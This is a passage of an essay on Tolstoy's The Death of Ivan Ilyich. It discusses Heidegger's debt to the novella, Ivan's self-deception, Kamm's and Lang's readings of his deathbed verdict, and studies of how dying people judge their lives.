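Medzhibovskaya, in *Tolstoy and Heidegger on the Ways of Being* (2017), quotes passages in which Heidegger argues that people reinterpret death as something that happens every day to others, which assures them that they are still alive. He adds that they treat fear of death as a weakness and indifferent calm as the proper attitude. Chapter I of the novella matches this closely. Ivan Ilyich's colleagues think, "Well, he's dead but I'm alive!", and Peter Ivanovich takes the look on his colleague Schwartz's face as a sign that he should not dwell on his own death, since that would be "yielding to depression".

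Heidegger mentions Tolstoy only once in *Being and Time*, in a footnote to section 51, as 戴遠雄 notes in *負死而生*, a Chinese article on the two writers. According to the blog post *The "social inconvenience" of death* (2007), the footnote is attached to a sentence saying that people often see the dying of others as a social inconvenience, or even as tactless. Similarly, in chapter VII, the people around Ivan Ilyich treat his dying like a bad smell in a drawing-room.

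Heidegger's footnote on the story in *Being and Time* credits Tolstoy with presenting "the disruption and breakdown of having 'someone die'" in one English translation, and the collapse of "this 'one dies'" in another. A student essay in Wheaton College's *Jameson Award Winners* connects the first wording with the public and the second with Ivan Ilyich's own conversion. The second wording also describes chapter VI rather well, since Ivan can no longer treat mortality as a fact about Caius and not about himself.

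Critics disagree about how much Heidegger owed to the story. Medzhibovskaya reports that William Irwin thinks Heidegger's footnote did not fully acknowledge the debt, whereas Robert Bernasconi thinks that comparing the two books distorts both. Repin argues in *Being-Toward-Death in Tolstoj's The Death of Ivan Il'ič* that Tolstoy anticipated the main features of what Heidegger calls an authentic understanding of death, but she thinks it would be problematic to call the story a precedent for his philosophy.

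Medzhibovskaya traces some of Tolstoy's influence on Heidegger through two German sociologists. Georg Simmel used the example of Caius, and Heidegger told the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer that a work of Simmel's had been fundamental to his own introduction to philosophy. Max Weber discussed Tolstoy's question of whether death means anything to modern people. The evidence for Weber's influence is weaker, because Heidegger did not acknowledge it and Medzhibovskaya has to infer it. Kaufmann complains that Heidegger took up problems from Kierkegaard and Nietzsche and restated them in academic jargon. If that is right, Heidegger could have arrived at many of these ideas without Tolstoy.

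The end of the story differs from Heidegger's account of death. Heidegger wants people to face death as their own, and he calls it "nonrelational" because their relations with others cannot help them face it. Ivan Ilyich loses his fear just after he feels sorry for his wife and son and tries to ask their forgiveness, trusting that God will understand the word he gets wrong. He then finds light, and "there was no death" (XII). According to Medzhibovskaya, Repin and A. G. Zavalyi see a conflict here, since Heidegger builds his philosophy on mortality and Tolstoy denies mortality.

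Steven Crowell has tried to bring Tolstoy and Heidegger closer. As 戴 explains, he uses the relationship between Ivan Ilyich and Gerasim to develop an ethics from Heidegger's work, and finds in it a healing power like that of love and compassion. But the compassion comes from Tolstoy, and Heidegger's footnote does not mention Gerasim.

### His opinion of his life

It is harder to show that Ivan Ilyich deceived himself about the worth of his life. If his life was good enough, as some theories of wellbeing imply, his favourable opinion of it was true and he was not deceiving himself. Even if his life was going badly, he may not have known it, unless he had evidence of it and a motive for ignoring that evidence.

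The best early evidence that Ivan deceived himself is how he came to treat the things he had done at law school that had disgusted him. Once he saw people of higher rank doing them, he managed "not exactly to regard them as right, but to forget about them entirely" (II), or to remember them untroubled. He stopped thinking about his wrongdoing without persuading himself that he had done nothing wrong, which suited a young man who wanted to be like the people above him. Adam Smith, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, thought that we often look away on purpose from whatever would make us think ill of ourselves.

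In chapter XI Ivan Ilyich recalls "scarcely noticeable impulses which he had immediately suppressed", and wonders whether they were the real thing and the rest of his life false. He must have been dimly aware of these impulses to suppress them, so he had some evidence that he did not fully share his superiors' values. But apart from the disgust he felt with himself at school, Tolstoy shows no such impulses in chapters II and III. For the others, readers have to rely on what Ivan remembers while in agony.

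One reason to think Ivan Ilyich was ignorant rather than self-deceived is that everyone he respected lived as he did. W. K. Clifford, a nineteenth-century critic of careless belief, imagined a shipowner who knows that his ship is dilapidated, stifles his doubts and sends it to sea, where everyone on board drowns. Ivan had hardly any doubts to stifle, since his superiors promoted him and the best people came to his parties. Neil Levy argues that someone with no doubts about a belief has nothing to prompt them to check it, so we should not presume that self-deceivers are responsible for their state of mind.

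Ronald de Sousa is stricter, since he thinks that people who let a stereotype shape their feelings are complicit in it and so deceive themselves. His main example is anger, which men tend to feel as indignation and women as guilty frustration, because of stereotypes about angry men and angry women. Ivan Ilyich's calm about his distance from his wife might count as self-deception on this view, since he had picked up his idea of marriage from the people around him. But de Sousa's remedy is to examine such assumptions critically, and nobody in Ivan's circle was likely to suggest that.

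The evidence that Ivan deceives himself is much better once he is ill. Whenever it occurs to him that he has not lived as he ought, he recalls how correct his life has been and dismisses the idea (IX). In chapter X he does so with an ironic smile, "as if someone could see that smile and be taken in by it". Since he is alone, the only person he could be deceiving is himself. He also has a motive, because if he has lived wrongly, he has lost "all that was given me" and cannot put it right (XI).

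So if Ivan's life was wrong, he was probably deceiving himself about it in his last weeks. That does not mean he had been doing so for twenty years, since he had much less reason to fear asking whether he had lived wrongly when he was well. He may have been content in those years because he was poorly informed, but there is little sign that he was suppressing better information.

### The lie about his illness

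In chapter VII, Ivan Ilyich suffers most from other people's lie "that he was not dying but was simply ill". The lie does not deceive him. It is closer to a pretence that he has to join in, and he does. He often comes close to telling his family to stop lying, but never has the spirit to do it. When his wife finds him panting with terror and asks what has happened, he says that he knocked something over (V). When a colleague calls, he longs for someone to cry over him but puts on a serious face and gives his opinion of a court ruling (VII).

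Lang defends the family and the doctors. He argues that Ivan Ilyich has no medical training and does not really know that he is dying. He also argues that a doctor's detachment is not wicked, and that the family are hoping against hope while they get used to the idea of losing him. Some of the text supports this. The first doctor refuses to say whether the illness is dangerous, which is evasive but not false (IV). A specialist later says that he cannot vouch for a recovery but that it is possible, and Praskovya Fedorovna weeps when she sees how hopefully her husband watches him go (VIII).

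But Praskovya Fedorovna's brother had told her before the New Year that her husband was "a dead man" (V). In chapter XI the doctor promises Ivan only that he can ease his sufferings, then goes into the drawing-room and tells her that only opium is left. Lang's defence fits the early consultations better than the last weeks.

Writers on medical ethics often use the story. Svenaeus (2019), in *To die well*, thinks the worst thing for Ivan Ilyich is that neither his doctors nor his family see or understand him and his suffering. Svenaeus thinks people can suffer in their bodies, in what they can do with others, and in the values that make their lives seem worth living. Ivan Ilyich is in pain, he makes mistakes in court and no longer enjoys bridge, and he comes to doubt everything he lived for. His doctors discuss his kidney and appendix. Svenaeus grants that doctors now treat pain far better,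 but he doubts that they are always better at understanding their patients, partly because they avoid discussing approaching death for fear of causing anguish. He wants them to ask what makes a patient's life worth living and what the patient fears most.

Ivan Ilyich wanted someone who would admit that he was dying and also pity him, as Gerasim did. This seems a better lesson than that doctors should simply tell patients the truth. He had already overheard the truth from his brother-in-law through a door, and he responded by lying down and thinking about his kidney (V).

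Asking Ivan about his values might not have helped at first. The pretence followed the "very decorum which he had served all his life long" (VII), so if a doctor had asked him early on how he wished to be treated, Ivan might well have said that he wanted everyone to be tactful and avoid unpleasantness. His values changed as he was dying, so the doctor would have had to keep asking.

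## Whether a dying person's verdict can be trusted, and whether it can rescue a life

Ivan Ilyich turns against his life over about a month, and he resists doing so for most of that time. His review of it begins one night in chapter IX, after he has sent Gerasim out of the room and wept. An inner voice asks what he wants. "To live and not to suffer," he answers. When the voice asks how, he says he wants to live as he used to, "well and pleasantly". But when he goes over the best moments, nearly all of them now seem "trivial and often nasty".

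Ivan Ilyich's childhood still seems good to him, and he finds some real good in the friendships and hopes of law school and in an early love for a woman. He is hardest on the later years, with their money worries and "deadly official life", and decides that he was "going downhill" while he imagined he was going up. When he first suspects that he has not lived as he should, he remembers the usher announcing the judge and protests that he is not guilty. Two weeks later he sees that "an explanation would be possible" for his agony if he could admit that he had lived wrongly, but he still refuses (X).

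In chapter XI Ivan Ilyich tries once more to defend his work and his family life, and feels that "There was nothing to defend". This brings no relief. The next morning he sees himself in his footman, his wife, his daughter and the doctor, hates them for it, and his suffering increases "tenfold". His wife persuades him to take communion, which softens him, but it also revives his hope of a cure. "To live! I want to live!" he says to himself. When she congratulates him, the hatred and the pain come back, and he starts to scream.

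Even then Ivan has not fully given up the belief that his life was good. During the three days of screaming he feels himself pushed into a black hole, and the narrator says this belief keeps him from getting through: "That very justification of his life held him fast" (XII). Then he falls through and concedes that his life "was not the right thing", but he feels that this can still be put right. He pities his family and loses his fear. For him all this takes a single instant, while the people at the bedside watch two more hours of agony. His widow later tells Peter Ivanovich about the screaming and his farewell, but doesn't mention any joy (I).

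### Kamm's case for a rescue

Kamm thinks Ivan Ilyich really is rescued, and her argument starts from three things he might fear. The first is deprivation, the loss of future goods, whether familiar ones such as bridge or new ones such as playing with grandchildren. The second is extinction, or ceasing to exist. The third is having wasted his life with no chance to put it right. Deprivation is more to be feared by people who have lived well, and waste by people who have lived badly.

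Kamm separates extinction from deprivation by imagining a man who can postpone his death by spending parts of his future in a coma-like limbo. He would get the same goods, spread over a longer period, so if he finds the offer attractive, he must mind extinction for its own sake. Lang, who sets out Kamm's argument in detail, replies that Ivan Ilyich has no such option. More life would bring him more goods, so the example cannot show that he feels two separate fears.

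On Kamm's reading, Ivan first fears extinction, then mainly deprivation, and finally waste. Accepting that his life was wrong frees him from the fear of waste. His life was a success by his old standards, since it was proper and pleasant and his superiors approved of it. Kamm infers that if Ivan accepts "without any backsliding" that it was wrong, he must have adopted new values. In that sense he is a new person, though his past is unchanged. The approach of death gives him the occasion to change, and he dies before he can change back, so his life ends at its high point.

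Kamm uses her example of immortal people to explain why Ivan can live well in his last moments, even though he has no time to achieve anything. She argues that "So what if it is a waste, if it will last forever" would be a bad motto for immortal people, so how well a person is living now cannot depend only on how much future they have.

This seems right about Ivan's last moments, but it does not redeem the decades before them. If an endless future cannot excuse an immortal for wasting the present, a good final hour can hardly excuse Ivan for wasting forty years. Kamm does not claim that the old life has been replaced, so she may mean only that his last moments were good, though her phrase "dies in triumph" suggests a larger claim.

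### Lang's five mistakes

Lang thinks dying makes Ivan Ilyich a worse person, and that he becomes calm by making a series of mistakes. The first, a small one, is to wonder where he is going, as if death were a strange new experience, when Lang takes it to be the end of experience.

Ivan Ilyich's second mistake is to expect happy memories to console him. They make him feel worse because they remind him of what he is about to lose. He decides that something must have been wrong with the pleasures themselves, when he could have concluded that remembering them is painful in his situation.

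He then looks to his life to explain why he is dying, as though death were a sentence and he had to enter a plea. Lang's evidence for this third mistake is good. Ivan's protest in chapter IX is a plea, and in chapter X he treats a confession as the only way to make sense of his suffering. An inner voice has just told him that the suffering has no reason, but he cannot keep this in mind.

The fourth mistake matters most. Lang compares Ivan to someone who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If the life he is losing was worthless, he need not mind losing it. Lang adds that Ivan cannot be fully aware of doing this, since nobody can believe a life was bad just because the belief would be comforting. The fifth mistake is to devalue people in the same way. Ivan finds his family and doctors false and uncaring, and even takes offence at their health, which makes it easier to leave them.

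Lang has to explain why disparaging his life at first makes Ivan feel so much worse. He answers that the consolation comes only when Ivan can no longer deny that he is about to die, and that in chapter XI Ivan's mood still swings between hope and resignation. The communion scene supports this, since Ivan is soon thinking about his appendix again. But Tolstoy gives another reason for the torment. Ivan thinks that he has lost everything he was given and that "it is impossible to rectify it" (XI). This is the fear of waste, which Lang says Ivan does not have. Ivan's relief comes with the thought that his life "could still be rectified" (XII). If he had consoled himself by deciding that the grapes were sour, he would have no reason to care about rectifying it.

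Ivan's pity for his family is also a problem for Lang's account. Ivan hates them most just after he condemns his life, when, on Lang's account, the hatred helps him let them go. At the end he needs that help more than ever, but the hatred disappears. Lang could reply that a man who no longer wants to live has stopped envying the living and can be kind to them. He could add that "it will be better for them when I die" is a convenient thought for a dying man. These replies might explain why Ivan stops resenting his family, but not why he asks to be forgiven.

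So Kamm's reading fits the last two chapters better. Lang is more convincing when he doubts that Ivan has become a new person and thinks that he would have lived in much the same way if he had recovered. In the communion scene, the closest thing to a test of this, a little hope is enough to bring back Ivan's old wish to live. But that scene comes before his final change, and he dies too soon for anyone to find out whether the change would have lasted.

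Even if Lang is right about Ivan's motive, Ivan's verdict may still be true. A wish for comfort can lead a man to a conclusion that happens to be correct, and Lang allows that Ivan's life may have been less happy and accomplished than he had supposed. But given that motive, the fact that Ivan reached the verdict is poor evidence for it.

### Whether the ending changes what came before

Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* offers Kamm some help in explaining how the end of a life could affect the value of the decades before it. Velleman imagines two lives with equal amounts of momentary wellbeing, one rising from a deprived childhood to a contented old age and the other falling from early triumph to late misery. He thinks most people would call the rising life better. Dorsey's *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (2015) also finds this idea plausible and asks what could explain it. Velleman's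 own explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. An election victory would reward a politician's years of struggle, whereas winning the lottery and retiring would make them superfluous.

In another of Velleman's examples, a couple have ten bad years of marriage. In one version they divorce and one of them is happy with someone else, and in the other their marriage becomes happy. The bad years are equally bad in both, but in the second they are the foundation of the later happiness, so they are redeemed and not merely outweighed.

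Ivan's illness could be redeemed in this way, because without it he would probably never have questioned his life. His career is harder to redeem, because he did not learn compassion by winning promotions, and his pride in how correctly he had lived held him back. On Velleman's account, his working years look more like the marriage that ended in divorce. The ending may even make them worse, by turning what had seemed a steady rise into a long mistake.

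Richard Kraut, in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, holds that the story of a life affects how well it goes only when it affects the person's experience. On this view, Ivan's reversal would add only whatever joy he felt in that single instant, and would change nothing about the life described in chapters II and III.

Readers may still feel that the ending redeems Ivan. In four experiments on judgments of moral character, Newman, Lockhart and Keil (*"End-of-life" biases in moral evaluations of others*, 2010) found that participants gave extra weight to how a person behaved at the end of life, even when the person had behaved in the opposite way for far longer. This happened only when the person changed deliberately and died immediately afterwards, seemingly because participants thought the change revealed the person's "true self". In chapter XI, Ivan similarly wonders whether the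 impulses he had suppressed were the real thing.

Discussing these experiments, Peter McGraw names Ebenezer Scrooge as probably the best-known example of a late change of heart. But Scrooge lives on and can keep his promises, while Ivan has time for only one gesture and a word that comes out wrong. Newman and colleagues call the extra weight people give to late behaviour a bias. That label assumes behaviour should count roughly in proportion to how long it lasts, which Kamm would deny. The experiments also concern moral character, and a man may become more admirable just before he dies without having had a better life. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of the feeling that Ivan's last moments make up for everything.

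### The religious ending

Marta Soniewicka, reviewing the book in which Kamm reprinted her essay, objects that Kamm leaves out the religious meaning of the ending. She points to Tolstoy's spiritual crisis and finds a religious and mystical level in the story alongside the moral one. She doubts that Ivan learns how to live. She says that he hears only silence when he asks what the right thing is, and that he takes comfort in God's understanding even though he himself does not understand.

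She is right that this matters to him, since he trusts God to understand his garbled "Forgive me". But he gets a little more than silence in answer to his question. He listens, feels his son kissing his hand, and soon afterwards thinks, "I must act". He seems to learn at least that the right thing is to stop making his family wretched.

The objection is also a problem for Lang, because Ivan's first mistake is a mistake only if death ends experience, and Tolstoy writes that in place of death there was light. Lang replies that Ivan shows no stable religious impulses and so has no deep reason to expect an afterlife. But in chapter IX Ivan cries out to God and weeps at God's absence. If his peace depends on God, readers who don't share Tolstoy's faith can't use the ending to show that honesty about a bad life is enough to remove the fear of death.

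### What dying people write and say

Healthy people may generally imagine dying as worse than it is. Goranson, Ritter and colleagues (2017) tested this in two studies in *Dying Is Unexpectedly Positive*. In the first, they compared blog posts by dying people with posts by 45 people recruited online, who imagined that they had terminal cancer and only a few months left. The blogs were by 25 people who later died, 20 from cancer and five from amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles. Of the 2,616 posts on these blogs, the researchers used the 597 written in the last three months of the bloggers' lives.

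The second study compared the last statements of 396 prisoners executed in Texas between 1982 and 2013 with statements by 117 people who imagined facing execution the next day, and with 188 poems from death row. A computer program counted the emotional words.

| Writers | Positive words | Negative words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminally ill bloggers, last three months | 3.43% | 1.70% |
| People imagining terminal cancer | 3.61% | 2.25% |
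| Prisoners' last statements | 9.23% | 2.61% |
| People imagining their execution | 6.37% | 7.00% |
| Poems from death row | 10.25% | 5.12% |

The small difference in positive words between the bloggers and the people imagining cancer was not statistically significant. The program counts "I am not happy" as positive, so people also rated the texts. Two groups of online raters found the real blogs more positive and less negative than the imagined ones, while trained research assistants found them less negative but not more positive. Averaged over both studies and all the methods, people about to die were roughly a third of a standard deviation more positive and half a standard deviation less negative than those imagining it. The bloggers also used more positive words as death approached.

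The bloggers chose to write in public, and the prisoners knew that others would hear their last statements, so some may have sounded more cheerful than they felt. Blogs also stop when their writers are too ill to continue, so they leave out anything like Ivan's three days of screaming. The results are still a reason not to assume that people near death are usually in despair. Goranson and colleagues suggest that people who imagine dying forget how readily they would find a favourable way of seeing it. Lang suspects that Ivan also finds a way to make death bearable, but does so by thinking worse of his life.

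None of this shows how dying people judge their lives. *The most common end-of-life reflections* (Ent and Gergis, 2020) gives more direct evidence, based on asking 124 hospice and palliative nurses what their patients talked about. Regret was a common theme, but so were gratitude, spirituality, legacy and concern for loved ones. The nurses thought that patients worried more about the people close to them than about their own illness and death, which is more like Ivan at the very end than Ivan reviewing his life. These reports are second-hand, and patients may not tell a nurse what they regret most. Popular lists of deathbed regrets are weaker evidence, because they are usually one carer's anecdotes, with no count of the patients who regretted nothing.

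For *A Model of Death Preparedness in Patients With Advanced Cancer* (2024), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues interviewed 12 patients in Wuhan, along with 11 relatives, 16 nurses and four doctors. The patients' average age was 44, close to Ivan's. The researchers chose "self-reconciliation in the struggle between life and death" as the theme that best tied the interviews together. Some patients had accepted their past, including its regrets. Ivan considers only two courses, condemning his whole life or insisting that all of it was correct, and these patients had done neither. Twelve people are too few to show how common this is, and the study included only patients who knew their condition and could talk clearly about it.

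Some hospitals help patients to review their lives. According to *The Present State of Existential Interventions Within Palliative Care* (2022), Ando and colleagues randomly assigned 68 terminally ill cancer patients either to a control group or to two interviews about their lives, a week apart and up to an hour each. Spiritual wellbeing improved more among the interviewed patients. Xiao and colleagues ran a similar trial with 80 patients with advanced cancer, and their life-review programme reduced existential distress. Ivan reviewed his life without an interviewer, and doing so made him much more distressed.

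*Meaning of Life Therapy* describes the aim of such reviews as resolving conflicts and giving the patient a sense that their life is complete. A patient might achieve this by seeing the past more accurately or by settling on a kinder version of it. Either would count as a success in these trials, because the researchers measured how patients felt.

A much larger survey would have the same limitation. Suppose nine out of ten dying people said they had worked too hard. They might have discovered what matters, or they might be undervaluing work because they no longer need the money. To tell which, researchers would need to know what the work had done for these people and their families, and would also need a view about what makes a life go well.

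A verdict on one part of a life is much easier to check than Ivan's verdict on his "whole life". In *Perspectives on existential loneliness. Narrations by older people in different care contexts* (2023), a man in specialised palliative care recalls that when he felt guilty about his mother, he gave her money or paid for her to travel. She had wanted him to sit at the kitchen table and talk to her for half an hour, which he had thought a waste of time. After she died, it turned out that she had never needed the money. A healthy relative could have looked at the same facts and agreed with his verdict.
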